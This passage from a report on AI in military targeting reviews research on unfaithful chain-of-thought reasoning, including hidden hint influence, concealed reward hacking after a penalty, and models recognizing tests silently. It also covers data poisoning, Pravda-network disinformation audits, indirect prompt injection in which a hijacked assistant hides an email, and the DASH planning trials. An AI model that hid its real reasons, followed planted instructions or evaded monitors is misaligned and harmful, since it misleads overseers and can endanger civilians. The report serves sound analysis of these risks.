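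Young's own, larger study tested 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on 498 exam questions in 41,832 runs. Written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. The rate also varied a good deal with the type of hint.

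| Hint | What the prompt adds | Reasoning acknowledges it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Expert opinion | A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags that appear to contain the answer key | 69.9% |
| Grading | The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Unauthorized access | Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

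The two hints that models acknowledged least often are also the two most likely to occur in a headquarters. One is the model's own earlier answers, which remain in a long conversation, like the guess about a battalion in Palantir's 2023 demonstration. The other is someone's opinion. An officer may well type "the colonel thinks this is a command post" before asking for an assessment. If the model then agrees and cites the antennas as its reason, the colonel will seem to have independent support.

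These percentages depend heavily on how researchers score the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 percent in Young's study, almost double Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the gap to blunter hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Even within his study, a second scoring method gave an overall rate of 82.6 percent instead of 69.7. For the expert-opinion hint, the two methods gave 97.3 and 53.9 percent. The method with the higher result counts any reasoning that contains a phrase such as "professor believes", while the other requires the conclusion to depend on the professor. The stricter standard is better for targeting, because a paragraph can mention as background that a building stands near a base and then present something else as the reason.

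The test can also count against a model unfairly. A change in wording sometimes shifts an answer for no clear reason, and if the model picks the hinted option by chance, the hint did not influence the answer and does not belong in the stated reasons.

### Hints that appear in the reasoning but not in the answer

A busy officer is more likely to read a model's final answer than the pages of reasoning behind it, if the software shows that reasoning. Young therefore searched both the reasoning and the answer for words related to the hint. In cases where the hint influenced the model, about 87.5 percent had such words in the reasoning, but only 28.6 percent had them in the answer. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero.

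*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) classifies 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced a model, according to where the model mentioned the hint. The hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4 percent of cases, in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4 percent, in neither in 11.8 percent, and only in the answer in 0.5 percent.

Young suggests that models recognize the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. That may be too strong, because his prompt told the models to select exactly one option, and a short reply leaves little room to discuss influences. But a summary for a commander is short too, and its designer has to decide whether to include the real reason. A log of the full reasoning would at least let an investigator find that reason later.

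### Unfaithful reasons without planted hints

Planted hints are artificial, and the same thing might not happen when nobody is trying to mislead the model. To check, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models ordinary comparison questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?". Models sometimes answered yes to both and wrote a coherent argument each time. The researchers tentatively attribute this to a bias toward "yes" or "no" that the models never mention in their arguments.

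The rates were low, reaching 13 percent for some production models but only 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. The same two models did much worse in Anthropic's hint test, but the figures have different denominators. Anthropic counted only answers that a hint had already changed, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues looked at ordinary questions, most of which give a model no reason to contradict itself. Their method also detects only cases that end in a contradiction, so a model that consistently ranks building A above building B for a bad reason would pass.

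Models can also depart from a document they have been told to follow. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) gave three models sources that conflicted with what their training favored and sorted the reasoning by type. In 65.1 percent of a Claude Sonnet model's cases, the reasoning argued that the source was misinformation, and the model then produced an unfaithful output. GPT-4o's typical failure was harder to notice because its reasoning discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the departure. DeepSeek-V3 stayed faithful in 81.3 percent of cases. An intelligence analyst often needs to know exactly what an unreliable source claimed, so a model that corrects the claim, even for a good reason, makes the record inaccurate.

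Some influences seem to act before the written reasoning starts. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), models trusted a source that described its methods in a professional style, and physically or mathematically impossible statistics barely reduced that trust. Both effects appeared whether the reasoning step was on or off, so the written steps neither caused the misplaced trust nor corrected it.

### Google's training run

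Developers could try to train this behavior away, but in one case that made the reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (using a shortcut to earn a high score without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

By the end, hacking-related terms in the reasoning had fallen by 61 percent, according to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). But features of the solutions that Google associates with hacking had risen by 26 percent, and the share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention had risen from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the two measures cover the same solutions, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had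 access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacking less. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

Anthropic's 2025 study found something similar without penalizing the models' reasoning. Young reports that training for good results made models use the hints more, but that their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

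A targeting program could create the same pressure by accident. Suppose a vendor asks officers to rate each explanation and trains the next version on their ratings. Officers would probably give low marks to "I recommended this building mainly because it is near a base". The next version might write explanations that officers rate higher while making the same recommendations.

### An invented case: the compound beside the base

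None of these studies used a fielded targeting system, and no public test of one appears to exist. The following case and its numbers are invented to show what such a test would involve checking.

A model recommends a walled compound 200 meters from a known militia base as a target. Its stated reasons are: "Pattern of life is consistent with a command post. Groups of men arrive before dawn, covered trucks unload at night, and lights stay on late." (Pattern of life is the military term for the routine at a place, as observed through surveillance over time.) A reviewer checks the drone logs and finds the men, the trucks and the lights on the dates given. The reasoning is also plausible, so the reviewer approves the recommendation.

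Now suppose that a test team gives the model altered copies of the file and runs each version 30 times.

| Version of the file | Runs that recommend a strike |
|---|---|
| Original | 27 of 30 |
| Same movements, but the compound is 5 km from the base | 4 of 30 |
| Ordinary household movements, still 200 m from the base | 25 of 30 |

The recommendation depends almost entirely on the distance. The movements that the reviewer spent time confirming have little effect on it, and they would be as consistent with a bakery as with a command post.

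Proximity to a base is legitimate but weak evidence; the Minab school stood beside a naval compound. A reviewer who knew that the recommendation depended on proximity would ask whether a wall separates the two sites, whether the compound has its own entrance, and who used it before the militia came. Given the stated reason, the reviewer instead checks the drone logs and finds nothing wrong.

The reviewer may also count one piece of evidence twice. If another part of the file already lists the compound's location as grounds for suspicion, the "pattern of life" looks like separate confirmation, even though the model labelled the movements suspicious because of the location. The error could repeat across a district, since the model would report suspicious routines at every building near the base, and each target package would contain different, accurate details.

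In such a test, the team has to change every reference to the location, or the model may react to the inconsistency. If distance and movements mattered only in combination, the file would need more than these three versions.

### The case for written reasoning

The edits in that example were possible because the model had given a reason. If the reason is "pattern of life", moving the compound should leave the recommendation much the same, and a test team can check that. A score of 0.87 doesn't give the team such a specific prediction to test. A written reason is therefore useful even when it is false, provided someone has the time and means to test it.

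Written reasoning is also often informative. In *Lie to Me*, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in most cases where the hint influenced the model, and in nine out of ten for the best model. Young also cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that imperfect reasoning can still help a monitor catch bad behavior, because it only has to correlate with the behavior, not reflect every internal step. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) take a similar position in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They recommend monitoring the reasoning alongside other safety methods, but warn that some misbehavior will go unnoticed and that later development choices could make this monitoring impossible.

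A model's stated reasoning is most trustworthy when the model needs it to do the task. Someone multiplying two long numbers on paper has to write down the real intermediate results, and a model working on a hard problem is in a similar position. Emmons and colleagues make this argument in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, which *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites.

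A model's written steps are better evidence of its real reasons in some targeting tasks than in others. A model may need to write down several steps to work out whether an aircraft can reach a target, wait there and return. If it writes a program to do the calculation, the stated steps are the ones that produce the result. But a model can decide that a compound "looks like" a command post without writing any steps. That decision is probably both the most important judgment in a target package and the one for which a model can most easily invent a reason.

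No single test covers all the ways reasoning can mislead, so a vendor that reports a good score on one test has ruled out only one problem. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* matches tests to problems. Adding hints to the prompt detects post-hoc rationales. Cutting or altering the reasoning shows whether the answer depends on it. Rewording the reasoning while keeping its meaning can expose hidden codes, because a model that has stored information in its exact choice of words will do worse afterward.

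Newer models also need to write out their reasoning less often. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers have raised the same concern about Astra. The version of ChatGPT that Maven's users have isn't public. If the Pentagon keeps moving to the newest models, its analysts may get better answers with less informative reasoning.

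### Reading the model's internal activity

In principle, a reviewer could skip the written reasons and examine the computation itself. At each token, a model produces activations, long lists of numbers that encode what it is processing. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for translating a model's activations into sentences. The method trains two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards closer matches between the original and the reconstruction. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had internally recognized that it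 was being tested but had not mentioned this in its output. Anthropic also reports a case in which a model had cheated on a training task and the method revealed internal reasoning about how to avoid detection.

For the compound beside the base, such a tool might report that the idea of a nearby militia base was active while the model wrote "pattern of life", which would show an analyst something the explanation left out. But the training rewards descriptions for allowing a good reconstruction, not for being true, so the two copies could in principle settle on text that rebuilds the numbers well but misleads a human reader.

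A more serious difficulty is that an idea can be active in a model without causing its answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether interpretability tools help an AI investigator predict which edits to a prompt will change a model's behavior. They began with unexpected behavior on real prompts. Google's Gemma-3-27B, for example, misstated the range of a small computer function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 attempts.

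The investigator then judged proposed edits like this one, either from the transcript alone or with one of three tools that read activations. None of the tools improved its predictions, and this held for both models under study and for investigators from three companies. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant feature and the behavior, but descriptions from the translation method linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behavior. In the compound example, a reader would see mentions of a base and a command post without learning that one had led to the other.

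This negative result has limits, because the models were fairly small and the same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests where researchers deliberately trained a hidden behavior into a model. Still, explaining an ordinary recommendation is closer to what Karvonen and colleagues tested than to searching for a planted behavior. A complete investigation by editing prompts cost them about one or two dollars, so for now a test team would learn more by altering the file and running it again. They also trained models to predict which edits would change the models' own answers, and the models improved even on kinds of prompts that were not in the training. Officers might eventually be able to get a useful answer by asking a model whether it would still make the same recommendation if the base were not there.

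The leading laboratories have become less ambitious about explaining models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from full reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Anthropic's team has made a similar shift. Lindsey reports that its tools now support monitors in production but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defense.

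These tools are harder to use in military settings because they need the model's activations, which an officer typing into Maven cannot see. Anthropic had no access to its deployed models, so it could not have examined a wartime recommendation this way. The Pentagon or its cloud providers would have to run the tools on classified networks, or save each prompt so that someone could replay it later on the same version of the model.

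## Tests of manipulation through planted open-source content

Planted content is text that an adversary puts where a model will read it, to change the model's output. It may be a false claim, such as a news story about rockets in a bakery's cellar, or an instruction to the model, such as to leave one unit out of a summary. The two need different defenses, because a filter that detects instructions will let a false news story through.

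### Training data, search results and an agent's reading

Developers train language models largely on the public web, so an adversary can publish pages and hope that the next model learns from them. Training may happen months later, and the adversary cannot choose which pages the developer keeps. If an assistant retrieves news or social media posts to answer questions, a page published in the morning can affect an answer that afternoon. Because an agent can act on the web pages, messages and files it reads, a planted instruction might change which records it looks up as well as what it writes.

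### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that spread pro-Russian articles in many languages. A French government agency exposed it in February 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a European language model. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims 33 percent of the time. The test covered 15 false narratives, according to Shumlianskyi (2025), in *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda*. In a second audit, NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), the failure rate on the network's claims was 24 percent. The audit counted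 non-answers as failures, so at most 24 percent of answers repeated a false claim.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found far less. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, repeated each one, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site. All 34 came from the ten prompts about obscure details, not the three about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had encountered data voids, topics with few reliable sources, and had used whatever they found.

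They also criticize NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, for not publishing the full set, and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. But the choice of prompts cannot explain the whole gap. Five of their prompts came from NewsGuard's report and produced 160 answers. Even if all 21 bad answers were among those, the rate would be 13 percent. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in scoring and in the chatbots tested.

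A third audit, *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), conducted for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, put 300 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages and counted citations of any source tied to the Russian state. Such sources appeared in 18 percent of the answers, but only two links led to the Pravda network. The rate rose from 11 percent for neutral questions to 18 percent for slanted ones and 24 percent for those that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. An officer who asks for "evidence that this building is a barracks" may similarly skew which sources a model cites, even if nobody planned it.

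Alyukov and colleagues have the better case on whether Russia has corrupted chatbots in general, because they published their prompts and separated repeating a claim from citing a site. Their explanation is less reassuring for targeting. They point out that ordinary users rarely ask very specific questions about poorly covered topics. Analysts building target folders ask such questions routinely. The researchers also accept that a campaign could aim at particular gaps in coverage, or data voids, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it mass-translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. A military deception planner, by contrast, would be trying to mislead analysts about a particular building.

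Data voids also open suddenly during fast-moving events. NewsGuard (2025) audited news claims from June and recorded a 40 percent failure rate, again counting non-answers. It attributed part of that rate to false claims that spread before accurate reporting existed. False claims would also spread ahead of accurate reporting in the first hours of a war.

### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

Data poisoning means adding documents to a model's training data to teach it something the attacker wants. Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with 600 million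 to 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training data. The number of documents also mattered more than their percentage when the hidden behavior was a switch from English to German, and when the team poisoned a later stage of training to make a model comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch.

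A state could therefore easily publish enough articles. At its 2024 rate, the Pravda network publishes 250 in about 37 minutes. But gibberish is easy to notice and of little use to someone trying to mislead a targeting staff. A useful attack would make the model misdescribe one place and behave normally otherwise, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether planted text can make a model state falsehoods about the world. A falsehood would probably be easier to plant about a provincial warehouse, which may have no correct text written about it, than about a famous place. On the other hand, the models in a targeting system are far larger than those in the experiment, and they usually answer from retrieved reports.

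Fine-tuning a model for one side's language doesn't guarantee that it will resist the other side's propaganda. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared four open models that shared a base but had further training for different language communities. It questioned them in Ukrainian, Russian and English on ten contested narratives about the war. The Ukrainian-oriented model was least resistant to Russian disinformation when the questions were in Russian, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. An army that adapts a model to its own language should also test it in the enemy's, since many of the documents it reads will be in that language.

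### How often agents obey planted instructions

Security researchers call an instruction hidden in material an agent reads an indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The hijacked assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary, so the user sees a list that looks normal. An agent that left out one report about a building would be just as hard to catch.

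Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for attacks of this type, because contestants could read the earlier conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. A real adversary would have to guess both, but might not need to know which model it faces. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time when the researchers replayed them.

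Low success rates also add up when an attacker can keep trying. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten and 63 percent within a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, the rate within a hundred attempts would have been about 99 percent, so some tasks must have been much harder to attack than others.

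Newer models differ widely in how often such attacks succeed against them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports Gray Swan's results on 1,804 attacks, chosen because they had worked on many models. Against Fable 5.1, they succeeded 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt and 1.0 percent within 15. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2 percent within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24 and 53 percent. Maven has moved from Claude to ChatGPT and Grok, so Claude's score is weak evidence about the current system. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded more often through tools and outside content than when typed directly into the chat. This matters for targeting because an agent preparing a target file would read a great deal of outside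 content.

### What an adversary could gain, and what stands in the way

Defense One expects open sources to become more valuable to Maven once a war begins, because social media may contain clues about where enemy forces are and how they are moving. Since the Minab strike, Central Command has also used more open-source information about civilian activity near targets. An enemy who knows this could falsely list an arms depot as a clinic to protect it, or falsely report that a commander is at a real clinic to draw a strike that kills patients and disgraces the side that fired. Even false reports that analysts eventually reject take up their time.

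An enemy would find it harder to tamper with much of the other information a targeting staff relies on. A classified network has no direct connection to the public web, so a model on it cannot open a planted page directly. To alter the target database, an enemy would have to break into the network. Satellites and drones record what is on the ground regardless of what anyone posts online. A human source may know people who work at a proposed target, and an analyst can check that source's track record. Target validation gives a lawyer and a senior officer another chance to object.

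Staff need open-source reports, so they bring them onto classified networks. Enemy-written material reaches these networks too, in intercepted messages and captured files. A commercial model also brings whatever it learned in training, including anything an adversary had planted on the web.

The false information in the Minab case came from an old American record, not from planted content. The measurements above come from civilian products and experiments, so they can't show how often planted content would get through a full targeting process.

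### Decoys, false radio traffic and summaries

Armies have long planted false evidence to mislead their enemies. In 1944 the Allies used dummy equipment and false radio traffic to suggest that a large army in southeast England was preparing to land near Calais. A German analyst who saw the equipment or heard the radio traffic still had to decide what it meant, and could compare one with the other.

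Planted text costs less than a dummy tank, and one page can reach every headquarters whose software finds it. If those headquarters use the same model, they may all make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation. An adversary can also test its text privately on the commercial version of a model, but it rarely sees how its decoys look on the enemy's screens.

Summarizing can also remove the signs that a source is suspect. An analyst who opens the page about rockets in the bakery might notice that the site is a month old, the translation is clumsy, forty other sites carry the same text, and the story names no witness. A model might summarize the page as "Local media report that militants store rockets in the bakery." The sentence is accurate and its link works, but an analyst who reads only the summary sees none of the warning signs.

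The audits found milder versions of this. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites, four used them to support a false claim. Alyukov and colleagues found that only one of the other 30 explicitly flagged a Pravda site as a source of disinformation, and about a third of the 30 presented the network as one side of "conflicting reports". Maristany de las Casas describes ChatGPT citing an Azerbaijani website's repost of an article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The article appeared beside verified sources, which made it look authoritative.

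Software could also make such signs easier to see. Few analysts have time to compare forty websites, but a program can count the copies, find the earliest one and print the site's age next to the claim. So whether summaries make deception easier depends partly on what designers program the software to keep.

### Defenses and their measured effect

Developers can remove known propaganda before training. *TildeOpen LLM* describes a filter that excluded blacklisted and EU-sanctioned domains, including the Pravda network. Filtering by domain stops the obvious sites but would miss the RT article on the Azerbaijani site. Maristany de las Casas recommends that chatbots either block state-attributed sources or label them with their origin and ownership. Labels suit intelligence work better than blocking, because analysts often need to know what an enemy is claiming. The test did not include labels,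 and a label can help a commander only if it stays with the claim when someone condenses the file into a brief.

Planted instructions are hard to block completely because a model receives its real instructions and the documents it reads as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to tell the two apart, but nothing in the sequence guarantees that they will. Anthropic adds probes, which inspect incoming text for anything that looks like an instruction. In its browser products, a second check can block dangerous actions. The system card gives results for Claude Fable 5.1 with and without these defenses.

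| Test | Successful attempts, without and with defenses | Tasks with at least one success, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, older automated attacker | 9.3% and 2.1% | 31 and 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 56.9% and 12.8% | 38 and 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer screen | 0.07% and 0.07% | 2 and 2 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 2.6% and 0% | 10 and 0 of 110 |

The probes stopped more than three-quarters of the stronger coding attacker's attempts that would otherwise have worked, but the attacker still succeeded at least once on 36 of the 40 tasks. It had trained on the same tasks and had 200 attempts at each. Anthropic considers this far more generous to the attacker than real conditions, and a real attacker who tried 200 times might well attract attention. The browser result is better, but those attacks were developed against an older model, and the attacker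 had only ten attempts per task.

In the coding tests, when a request triggered a separate filter for dangerous cyber requests, the software passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, every successful attack came through that older model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. A buyer who checks only the name of the main model could therefore miss the weakest part of the system.

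Training on more attacks isn't a reliable fix either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may repeat the same attack many times. Dziemian and colleagues favor designing limits into the whole system, such as keeping untrusted text away from the part that decides what to do. An assistant that reads web pages but cannot query databases or send messages can do less damage if someone hijacks it, though it can still write a misleading summary.

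These measures against instructions don't help with a false claim that contains no instruction. To check such a claim, analysts need evidence the adversary didn't write, and copies of one story count as only one report. Suppose analysts think there is a 10 percent chance that the bakery holds rockets, and that a report of rockets is three times as likely if the rockets are there as if they are not. Three independent reports would raise the chance to 75 percent. If all three are copies of one report, the chance rises only to 25 percent. If the adversary would have published the story whether or not the rockets were there, the chance stays at 10 percent.

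A radar image or a drone video of crates going into the cellar would be better evidence than a fourth article, though an enemy can also stage deliveries, with more effort and risk. Sensors help much less with claims about what a building is for or who is inside. A camera can show that a clinic exists and that cars stop there at night, but not whether the man on the second floor is a commander or a patient.

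## Trials and simulations of agents that task sensors and assemble strike options

An analyst who doubts a report about a building can ask for a drone to look at it. Defense companies are now building agents that make such requests themselves, match weapons to what the drone finds and draft options for a commander. The US armed forces have tested parts of this work in experiments and exercises, which mostly measured speed. Outside the military, researchers have put language models in charge of simulated countries in a crisis and counted the civilian targets the models attacked.

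### From an alert to three options

In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, chose Scale AI to lead Thunderforge, a prototype that uses agents to help plan large operations. According to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans*, Thunderforge combines data-sharing software from the defense company Anduril with language models from Microsoft and Scale AI. Its first users are the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Scale AI promised in *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025) that the agents would work "always under human oversight".

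Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) describes planning in which an agent turns a planner's typed question into commands for simulation software. Other agents read the results, write a report and can start new runs with changed assumptions. At present such simulations need specialists and can take days, so staffs often drop them first in a crisis. If ordinary planners could run them in hours, commanders might get tested plans.

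Scale AI is also building agents that monitor sensors. When a ground sensor picks up an unusual vibration, for example, one agent passes the coordinates to another, which points a camera or a drone at the spot. If several sensors trigger at once and the network is short of capacity, the software ranks the events by threat and drops or summarizes data from lower-ranked locations.

The U.S. Army's research laboratory took COA-GPT, an experimental program that drafts and compares courses of action, to a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. Officers can direct it by drawing on a shared map, because conveying a commander's intent to the software in words has proved difficult. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) says the aim is to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but it reports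 no results. Heininger's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (2025) reports that in Ivy Sting, another series of exercises, the 4th Infantry Division trained models to recognize targets in sensor data and nominate them. The commander then decides whether to order a fire mission.

Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced on June 25, 2026, is the most ambitious of these projects. Its agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into options "within seconds", according to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the announcement from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). Perez, a reporter at the trade publication MeriTalk, writes that the first uses will include "predictive targeting", which presumably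 means forecasting where targets will appear. The department says in its announcement that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

That promise covers the final choice, but much of the selection happens earlier. If agents found a suspected missile launcher outside a town and offered the commander an airstrike, rocket artillery or an attack drone, the software would already have settled several questions.

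| Step | What the software has settled | What the three options might leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | This vehicle is unusual enough to investigate | Vehicles just below the threshold |
| Sensor tasking | The drone should look here | The road that the drone stopped watching |
| Identification | The vehicle is a launcher | The second-best match, a crane truck |
| Records | These reports are relevant | A report filed under the town's old name |
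| Weapon matching | Only weapons that can arrive within 20 minutes count | A smaller bomb that would take 40 |
| Final selection | These three plans score best | Waiting, and how the software calculated the scores |

A human staff also narrows the choices, but the officer who ruled out the smaller bomb may remember why. Software can offer something similar only if it saves the rejected plans and the reasons for rejecting them, and if someone has time to read them.

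Scale AI expects people to intervene in fewer of these steps. It wants commanders to move from being "in the loop", where they approve every action, to "on the loop", where they supervise the agents and step in only for the most important decisions. In the example, the commander would still choose among the three attacks, but probably nobody would have looked at the crane truck.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

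The best public figures on machine-made plans come from the Air Force's DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments. In each two-week event, software teams built planning tools and tested them with battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. According to Breaking Defense, the work follows an Air Force model that divides a battle into "actionable entities" and proposes an action for each, such as striking a hostile unit or resupplying a friendly one.

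| Experiment | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible, permissible and desirable | Decisions seven times faster with the tools | Errors on par with people's |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes | Accuracy on par with people's, but some plans unworkable |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draft courses of action across air, sea, space and cyber operations | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | 97% valid for the best tool, 48% for people |

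In the first experiment, the battle managers worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the new tools. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that the tools also produced three times as many valid solutions. Because the unaided round came first, practice may explain some of the improvement, but it is unlikely to explain a sevenfold one. The tools had to stay within the rules of engagement, so software was making a first judgment on what was permissible, which officers and lawyers normally decide.

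The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software in the second experiment was about as accurate as humans. But Major General Robert Claude told reporters that some of its plans weren't completely viable, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of a tool that chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. These accounts can both be right, since people working under pressure also make bad plans. Claude blamed the short development time and expected later versions to do better.

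An officer would notice a plan that sent tanks on an air mission but might well miss the cloud, which makes the tools' speed less useful than it looks. In one case in DASH 2, 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, although one adjustment to the algorithm would have raised that above 90 percent. At 70 percent, about three in a set of ten plans are bad. If an officer needs two minutes to check each plan, the set takes 20 minutes, longer than the human team spent writing its three. Ten plans may still be worth the extra time, but they would take about 20 minutes to produce and check rather than eight seconds.

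Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No commander will read that many, and if the screen shows only three, the rule used to select them has filtered out 99 percent of the solutions before anyone sees them.

DASH 3 produced the most impressive result, and *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) gives the official account. The 97 percent is the score of the best of several tools, and the Air Force has not published the others' scores. The tool's developers had also cleaned up the spreadsheets and rewritten the briefing documents so their software could use them. *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026) adds that the organizers deliberately took the human planners outside their normal training and put them under stress. The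 planners had about 20 pages to read beforehand and an hour to solve the problems. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience with electronic warfare.

These conditions probably lowered the human score, but war also brings stress and unfamiliar problems, so the comparison still has some value. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the effort, pointed out that people forgot details of the briefing, while the best software did not. He also said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps toward a plan that forces can carry out.

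The organizers observed no hallucinations in DASH 3, but they could not fully simulate the weather and instead manually announced effects such as airfield closures. The experiment was therefore a weak test of whether the tools still made the kind of mistake the general described after DASH 2.

The published results don't show how often battle managers approved a bad plan that a tool had recommended. Researchers from the Air Force Research Laboratory collected performance and workload data that might answer this question. The official account of DASH 3 instead emphasizes that participants' trust in AI grew. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and said that this increased her trust. Her trust was justified if she could tell which parts of those outputs needed fixing.

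The latest event added a crew led by a Space Force officer, rules of engagement that changed during the scenario, and a government-owned program that connects competing companies' tools. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports favorable comments from participants but gives no figures for speed or validity.

### Tests with Army students and with Scale AI's agents

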